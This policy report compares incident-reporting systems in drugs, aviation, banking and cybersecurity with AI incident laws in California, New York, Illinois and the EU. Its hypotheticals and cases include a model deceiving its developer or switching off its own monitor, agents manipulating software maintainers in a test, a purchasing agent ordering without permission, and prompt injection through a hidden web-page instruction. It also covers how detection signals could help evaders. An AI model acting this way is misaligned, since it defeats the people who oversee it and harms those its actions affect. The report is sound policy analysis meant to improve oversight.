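Dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows what this adds. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, but couldn't tell from them whether the drug was unusually dangerous or doctors were reporting more because it was new. A Mini-Sentinel query made it possible to compare bleeding rates. In 2012 the FDA reported that, per day of use, bleeding in the gut and brain had been 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin, the older alternative, as among new users of dabigatran. That was reassuring, but a query that is too simple can mislead even when it draws on the right records, and this one made little allowance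 for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA reported a more careful study of over 134,000 Medicare patients, which found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more in the gut.

A regulator could query AI developers in the same way, asking how many times per million runs an agent spent money without permission. The developers would keep the prompts and monitoring details. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. They would also have to report their detection rates, because otherwise a developer with poor monitoring would look safest.

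A similar system for AI would also face a conflict of interest that Sentinel mostly avoids. An insurer usually has little reason to hide the harms of a drug that another company makes, while an AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. The regulator would therefore need someone to check the answers against a sample of the raw records. It would also have to limit narrow questions, which can reveal single cases just as small cells in a table can.

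### What made people report

ASRS is the system people most often want to copy. Wei and Heim say it succeeded because it removes identities and limits enforcement, and because the FAA involved the industry early in the design. But these features don't guarantee success. NASA runs a very similar system for railways, and only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it didn't work.

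Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would accept such a system as readily as pilots did. The developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Far more organisations would have to take part, because AI incidents occur in many industries.

Wei and Heim's nine case studies cover nuclear power, aviation, healthcare, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail and workplace safety. Near misses matter in many of these fields because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If the ratios for AI agents were similar, a developer that recorded only harm would miss most of what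 it could learn. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished for them. Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

The law usually requires severe harm to be reported, but its wording affects what companies actually report. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A loosely drafted exemption for sensitive detection details could likewise lead AI developers to leave incidents unreported.

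Collecting reports from several kinds of people also helps. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. In the pump case, the dental practice or the supplier might report an incident that the developer's monitors had missed.

### When readers want to beat the monitor

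ASRS publishes the story without the reporter's name. This works well because the story of a misunderstood clearance can help every pilot and gives almost nobody a way to do harm. Leaving out the developer's name wouldn't make the story of the thirty accounts any safer to publish, because the danger is in the story itself. The ASRS approach therefore suits honest faults like the pump order much better than deliberate misuse.

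The airlines in ASIAS worry mainly about blame and commercial secrets, and Sentinel's participants worry mainly about patients' privacy. Removing names or combining records addresses most of both concerns. Neither method does much to protect a detection signal, which can be just as useful to an evader without names.

Trial committees face the problem most like evasion, because they withhold results that people would act on. Once the last patient's data is in, the sponsor can publish everything without spoiling the trial. But several years after an incident, a developer may still be using the signal that exposed the thirty accounts, so it can't simply copy the rule of publishing everything at the end.

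At least one program has tried to use an aviation design against people who want to escape detection. In 2012 the US health department, with MITRE's help, modeled a partnership against healthcare fraud on ASIAS. Its members, which include insurers, government agencies and law enforcement, share data with a trusted third party. Fraudsters who learned the members' detection methods could change how they bill, which gives members a reason for secrecy that airlines never had.

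## How do banks and security teams share data that adversaries want to read?

Banks and computer security teams have spent decades sharing data about people who would change their methods if they read it. When a US bank files a report about a customer, it doesn't tell the customer that the report exists. Security teams share their warnings more widely, but they mark each one with who may receive it or withhold technical details until a fix is ready.

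### Reports the customer must not hear about

A US bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things:

- The money comes from a crime, or someone is trying to disguise where it came from.
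- Someone designed the transaction to evade the banking rules, for example by splitting a deposit.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

Anyone can read the rule that banks must report suspicious transfers, but it helps a launderer much less than the $10,000 threshold for cash reports does. Whether a transfer looks suspicious depends on what the bank knows about the customer. A car dealer and a florist could make identical deposits, and the bank might report only the florist.

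The bank has 30 days to file its report with FinCEN after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect yet. If the laundering is still going on, it must also call the police immediately. It keeps the supporting documents for five years and gives them to investigators or regulators on request. FinCEN therefore gets a case report, while most of the raw records stay at the bank.

Nobody at the bank may disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or anything that would reveal that one exists. If a court demands a SAR, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Government officials face a similar ban. Violations can lead to large fines and up to five years in prison.

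A bank may share the transactions and documents behind a suspicious activity report (SAR) more freely than the report itself, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may talk to a customer about possible fraud on the same condition, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could ask a customer about an agent's odd purchases without saying whether the developer had reported them to the authorities.

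The secret is harder to keep once the bank acts. A customer whose account closes the day after a large transfer can guess why. Police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so that they can watch it. They might ask the same of a developer, but leaving the thirty accounts open would let the break-in continue. The developer would need a way to limit what the accounts could do.

The secrecy also harms innocent customers, who can't correct a mistaken report that they don't know about. Some lose their accounts without an explanation.

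### Who can read the reports

FinCEN keeps SARs in a database that approved staff at law enforcement agencies and bank regulators can search. Banks can't search it, so a bank doesn't find out from FinCEN that other banks have reported the same customer.

Banks can partly get around this by sharing information with each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, protects them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Each bank must register with FinCEN and check that the other has done so. They can compare customers and transactions and file a joint SAR, but neither may otherwise reveal that it has filed one. Two AI developers with the same protection could compare the payment details behind the thirty accounts and might discover that each had seen half of the operation.

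Under Section 314(a), FinCEN sends banks a list of investigators' suspects, and the banks search their records and report any matches. The banks must keep the list confidential. Sentinel also sends its questions to whoever holds the data, but its questions about drug side effects aren't secret.

FinCEN's public advisories are more general, describing warning signs without giving any bank's alert thresholds. In November 2024, for example, it published an alert about criminals who use AI-generated images to get past identity checks. One warning sign was a photograph that didn't fit the customer's other details. FinCEN said that no single sign proves fraud, and asked banks to include a set phrase in any related SAR so it could find those reports later. Criminals can read the alert too, but they don't learn how a particular bank combines the signs or how many it takes to trigger a review.

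### Millions of reports and few replies

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) from banks and other financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year, about 12,600 a day. Banks have good reason to file when in doubt, because they can be fined for missing a suspicious transaction and the rule shields them from lawsuits over the reports they make.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the SARs. The group wants lighter rules. Follow-up is also an imperfect measure, because an investigator can use a SAR without contacting the bank. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used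 banks' reports, including SARs, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The two findings can both be true if investigators search the database often but most reports are of no interest to them.

Banks rarely find out which of their suspicious activity reports (SARs) were useful. GAO found in 2019 that they did not regularly get feedback, which makes it hard for them to improve their alerts. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal leaves out several changes that Congress called for in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, including revising SARs, more openness about how agencies use them, and better information sharing under section 314(b), according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). If a regulator collected reports of every AI near miss and never replied, developers could likewise end up filing whatever seemed safest for them.

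The secrecy has also failed. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. A FinCEN official had given SARs to a reporter and later went to prison for six months. The leak gave journalists confidential suspicions about named people, but it also revealed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported. The public could not have learned this from the advisories or a count of SARs.

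### Marks that limit how far a warning travels

Security teams often want many organisations to read a warning quickly, so they can't rely on a single confidential database. They use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information. A British government body developed it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version dates from 2022. The examples in the table are invented.

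| Mark | Who may see the information | Example from the thirty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The suspected identity of the group's leader |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The signal that exposed the accounts |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | The group's network addresses |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels | How the group divided its work |
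| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to shipping companies on protecting their systems |

The sender chooses the mark, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. A security firm can warn its customers about an address marked TLP:AMBER, but it can use one marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT only to protect itself.

TLP restricts who may read a warning but doesn't restrict what they may do with it. If a recipient blocks the group's addresses, the group will notice even though nobody has leaked anything. Some teams therefore add a second set of marks, the Permissible Actions Protocol, which limits recipients to actions the attacker can't see. A developer that shared the addresses during an investigation would need to set a similar limit.

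TLP also depends largely on trust. It isn't a legal classification, so unless a contract adds a penalty, someone who ignores a TLP label may lose only access to future warnings. The threat of losing that access works best in a small group whose members expect to need each other again.

Many of these groups are information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which companies in one industry set up to exchange warnings. Banks set up theirs in 1999. A member typically sends a report to the centre's staff, who can check it, remove the member's name, mark it and send it to the other members. The staff can also split a report into two, one listing the addresses and marked amber, the other describing the method and marked green.

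Members may read the warnings and contribute nothing. *Incident reporting for AI safety*, by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, quotes a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues that explains why. An organisation that admits to an incident harms its own reputation, while everyone benefits from the lesson. Government programmes can also depend heavily on a few contributors. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators exchanged through the government's free automated service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

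An incident-sharing hub could reward contributors with better access to data. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, costing $10–25 million a year. Organisations that report incidents would get earlier or fuller data than the public. They would lose that access if they refused to let other contributors see their reports, but would keep it if they let the hub circulate a redacted, anonymous version. This seems fair, though a company with very few incidents would have few reports to offer in exchange, and the hub couldn't easily tell it from a company hiding its incidents.

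### The law that protects sharing

Companies that share information about attacks worry about lawsuits and antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects them from liability, exempts their exchanges from antitrust law, and keeps what they tell the government out of public-records requests, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains.

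The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The addresses behind the thirty accounts would probably qualify, because the group used them to break into a company's systems. The purchasing agent's order for an unwanted pump probably wouldn't, because nobody attacked anything. A developer that warned others about the agent might therefore lack the Act's protection.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

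| Period | Standing of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Temporarily extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | Extended to September, then to December |

The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it covered both gaps. But companies could not have counted on that when deciding what to share during the gaps.

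The Act now expires on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. The House text would also add a definition of AI to the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

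Thirty-five business associations have told Congress that fast sharing depends on the Act, but Computer Weekly reports that the six-week lapse in 2025 seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. The lapse is weak evidence about what would happen if the Act ended permanently, because companies may have expected Congress to renew it soon or relied on contracts they already had. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone networks, but companies might have shared information without it.

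The Act protects only voluntary sharing. A separate 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### A sharing centre for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

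The centre's legal foundation is also uncertain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the administration's plans for AI security rely heavily on voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act. CISA's role has become less clear too. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA is missing from public accounts of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told him that this could hamper the task force's work with critical infrastructure operators.

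In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC argues for using the existing industry centres instead of building a new one. It is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the outcome. But a bank that criminals attack with AI can already report the attack to an existing centre, and a second centre could split the evidence. The case for a new centre is stronger for control incidents, such as an agent ignoring its limits. The same problem may occur in a bank, a hospital and a dental practice, and no existing industry centre would receive reports from all three.

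### Telling the vendor first

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction on a web page can make a widely used purchasing agent place orders. The usual steps are:

1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw and enough detail to reproduce it.
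2. **Embargo.** Both sides keep quiet for an agreed period while the vendor confirms the flaw and works on it. If other companies use the same code, the vendor or a neutral coordinator may tell them in confidence.
3. **Fix.** The vendor releases a patch or changes the service it runs.
4. **Publication.** The vendor announces which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and what users should do.
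5. **Technical detail.** The researcher explains how the flaw works, often after users have had time to install the patch.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team normally publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch is released.

| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
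|---|---|
| Releases a patch on 10 May | 9 June, 30 days after the patch |
| Releases no patch by 30 May | 30 May, day 90 |
| Arranges a short extension and releases a patch on 8 June | 29 June, day 120 |

The extension can last up to 14 days and shortens the 30 days users would otherwise have to install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

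In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it also gives the public early notice of flaws. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. One purpose is to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, since a patch doesn't protect their customers until those companies adopt it. The notice may show attackers where to look, but if the product is an operating system, they still have to do most of the work of finding the flaw. A notice about a very small program would help them more.

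In its early notices, Project Zero announces that a report exists but withholds the facts behind it, while a bank may share the facts behind a SAR but must hide that the SAR exists. The difference makes sense because a money launderer can move after learning of a report, whereas a software flaw stays where it is. A developer could safely announce that it was investigating an unwanted purchase and would explain the cause within 90 days, but announcing an investigation into the thirty accounts would warn the group.

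Embargoes sometimes fail because too many people need to know. Researchers told Intel in 2017 about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, and the companies involved planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Programmers had to change the Linux operating system first, and those changes were public. Outsiders worked out from them that something serious was wrong, and the companies had to publish on 3 January.

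Trusted partners can leak as well. Microsoft gives selected security firms early details of flaws so they can prepare protection for their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before it had fully fixed them, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. It later stopped giving some Chinese firms working demonstrations of attacks and gave them general descriptions instead, although no leak had been publicly proved.

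### When AI finds the flaws

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Poor reports take up time too. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving many worthless ones written with AI. Like FinCEN, they had more reports than they could use, but curl had only a few volunteers to read them.

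The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, it is meant to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws and to help industry and government engineers decide which to fix first. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and then notifies vendors through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House has not said which companies take part. Industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), so a lapse in December could disrupt it.

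AI developers have also written rules for disclosing the flaws their own models find. OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed disclosure deadline by default, which gives overworked maintainers more time but slow vendors less reason to hurry. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all still unpatched, and that people would check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers. Unlike OpenAI, it set a deadline, promising to publish the details of the flaws it mentioned in the announcement within 135 days of reporting each one.

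Anthropic also published hashes of documents it was keeping secret. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April.

An AI developer could do this with incident records. On the day it closed the thirty accounts, it could publish a hash of its case report and give the report itself only to a regulator. If the report were published years later, outsiders could use the hash to check that it was the original. The developer would have to add random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against the hash. The hash wouldn't show that the report was true or complete, so someone would still have to check it against the raw records.

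### MITRE's version for AI incidents

MITRE, the non-profit company that holds the airlines' data for ASIAS, applied several of these ideas to AI in October 2024. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative lets an organisation confidentially report an incident that affected its AI system. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with contributors. More than 15 organisations worked on the project, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the banks' ISAC.

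The initiative is part of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues list as a useful resource on AI incidents. Contributors can exchange the details of a case privately, while the public catalogue describes the method in general terms. This resembles the division between SARs and FinCEN's advisories.

MITRE's scheme suits attacks on AI systems better than control incidents. A catalogue of attackers' methods has an obvious place for a case in which someone hides a command in an email and an assistant obeys it, but not for one in which an agent buys a pump on its own initiative. As with ASRS, removing names won't hide the signal that exposed an attack, so MITRE's staff would have to look for such details separately.

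Participation is voluntary, so a developer can report an embarrassing but harmless case and withhold a serious one. MITRE has no power to search the developer's logs.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Audience | Detail | Delay | Penalty for leaks | Feedback to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN, police, regulators | Full case report, with records on request | 30–60 days to file; no planned publication | Fines and up to five years in prison | Rare |
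| Section 314(b) | Other registered firms | Customers and transactions, but not the SAR | None fixed | Possible loss of legal protection | Direct, from the other firm |
| ISAC using TLP | Members, and others if the mark allows | Indicators and described patterns | None fixed | Mostly loss of trust and access | Warnings from other members |
| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor, then the public | Full for the vendor, little for the public at first | Often 90 days, then 30 more for details | Exclusion from future early notice | The vendor's reply, a fix and often public credit |
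| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Contributors | Anonymised cases | None fixed | No special legal penalty | Other contributors' cases |

Those who report information get the most useful feedback when the recipient needs their help. A software vendor has to answer the researcher's questions to repair its product, and a bank that asks another about a customer usually has something to offer in return. FinCEN can use a suspicious activity report without replying to the bank that filed it, so an AI regulator would probably have to be required to give feedback.

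The banking rule is also the only design in the table that lets an outsider look for cases that should have been reported. Examiners can inspect a bank's monitoring and demand its documents, while an ISAC or MITRE has to rely on what members choose to send. Even these powers don't guarantee adequate monitoring. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024, US prosecutors said its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, although regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring.

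## What must AI developers report, and what may they withhold?

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents to the government. New York and Illinois will add similar requirements on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to publish an account of an incident, and the public generally has no right to see the reports.

The EU's rules come from its AI Act and a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

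| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
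| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General | The European AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public-records law | Exempt when passed to other agencies | Reports exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
| What developers may redact | Published documents, on five grounds | Published documents, on the same grounds | Published documents, on the same grounds | Published summaries, to protect safeguards and commercial secrets |

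If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The new office can write detailed rules, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers' duties in New York may become more specific than those in the statute. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Some of its duties start after January 2027, including an annual outside audit that begins in 2028.

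### What triggers a report

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gets into a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
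4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

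These thresholds are very high. If an agent stole $900 million and injured nobody, the theft probably wouldn't count under the second heading. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody got hurt, which might be months later or never.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that a duty to report a disaster on this scale adds little because the government will hear about it anyway. They would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

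Only the fourth heading covers events that have done no harm, and it covers only deception aimed at the developer. In the British test, agents tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software, who had no part in developing the models, so even a serious attempt wouldn't count. The purchasing agent's pump wouldn't count either, nor would the thirty accounts, because people were directing the model and the damage to the shipping company fell far short of $1 billion.

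The EU's definition of a serious incident is closer to the OECD's. It covers cases where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum of 50 people or $1 billion. The EU's duties also reach more developers. They apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver, while the state laws start at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

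The Code adds a category that is missing from the Act's definition. Kodama and Chen give its deadlines:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A fatality | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

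A company that signed the Code would therefore have five days to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone was injured. It would probably also have to consider whether the break-in at the shipping company, carried out through the thirty accounts, was a serious cybersecurity breach.

### When the clock starts

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test to start its deadline.

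Suppose staff notice on a Monday that a model has been switching off its own monitor, and they spend three weeks establishing that it did so deliberately. In New York and Illinois, what they knew on Monday might be enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which would make the report due on Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would make the report due 36 days after that Monday.

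Developers have a good reason to wait before reporting, since early findings are often wrong. The Code therefore asks for several reports. If a signatory became aware of a serious cybersecurity breach on 1 March, its first report would be due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 10 April, the final report would be due within 60 days, by 9 June. California and Illinois allow developers to amend their reports when they learn more but don't require them to.

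### What goes into a report

A report to California needs only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's reporting form has the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Illinois's form has them too.

Most such reports could leave out detection details entirely. If a model injured somebody, the developer could describe the injury without mentioning which alert went off or how long staff took to respond. This is harder under the fourth heading, because the developer has to describe how a model got around its monitoring to explain why the event qualifies, and other people could use that description to do the same. So the reports that most need protection are those about incidents the laws cover even when they cause no harm.

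California's legislature justified keeping the reports secret by finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, so if one company reported a weakness that its competitors' models shared, the office would have no explicit way under the law to warn them.

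An EU report is much fuller. It includes a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model, and the fixes the developer has made or recommends. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how OpenAI detected it, how long detection took, how secure the test environment was, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A California report could omit all of this and still be complete, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand more. The first two items are detection details, so although a regulator has good reasons to ask for them, they belong in a confidential report. The state of the test environment could probably be public once OpenAI had repaired it.

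### What developers may redact

The state laws' redaction rules cover the documents developers must publish, mainly their safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models. Part of a framework describes how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so it may well discuss detection.

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is nearly identical.

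For example, a developer might remove a paragraph about linked accounts and write: "We have withheld the signs we use to link accounts, because publishing them would help users avoid detection." Readers would then know roughly what was missing. The public-safety ground fits this case well. The trade-secret ground is more worrying, because a company could use it to hide a weak monitor as easily as a clever one, and readers couldn't tell which.

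Someone has to read the unredacted text to check what a developer withheld. California requires developers to keep that text but doesn't appoint anyone to review it, so it would probably become available only if the Attorney General sued. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show it the unredacted versions of everything they publish. Developers can, for instance, make the auditor read the documents on their premises and forbid copying. They then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

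The state may see less than the auditor. The Illinois agency and the Attorney General can ask for the audit report, but the developer may give them a version with the same kinds of redactions as the public one. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some of them. A developer could still argue that the law lets it withhold a detection signal from the state.

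The EU Code lets signatories withhold more from the public than from the regulator, the AI Office. Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and they may remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. In incident reports to the AI Office, they may redact only what other EU law requires them to, so they can't withhold the cause of an incident just because it would help evaders.

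### The annual summaries

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois's first summary is due by 1 January 2029.

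Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because the laws cover so few of them. If the California report mentioned one case in which a model deceived its developer, reporters would have only a few companies to ask. The office could avoid this by giving a single total for all four kinds of incident, but a total of two or three would be of little use.

The first report could also be almost empty. *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026), says that no known case of an agent breaking out had clearly met the states' definition. A count of zero would then reflect the definition much more than the models' behaviour. The office could reduce confusion by printing the definition next to the figure.

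Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries might include incidents that fell short of the reporting threshold. But access is limited to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a threat to national security.

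### Who would notice a missing report?

The developer first decides whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If it decides wrongly or dishonestly, officials have few ways to find out. Members of the public can also report these incidents, and a hospital or company that an AI agent harmed might well do so. California's office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

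Employees are better placed to challenge a manager's decision to misclassify an incident. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities that the company has broken the law, or to silence them by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained. An engineer who thought an incident had been misclassified could use either route. But the protection applies only where there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or created a specific and substantial danger, and with a definition this uncertain, a cautious employee might keep quiet.

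California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one missing report is less than 0.2% of that. Smaller companies that train very large models also have to report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect the law to produce evidence for later laws, but they write that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at the office that receives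 the incident reports.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

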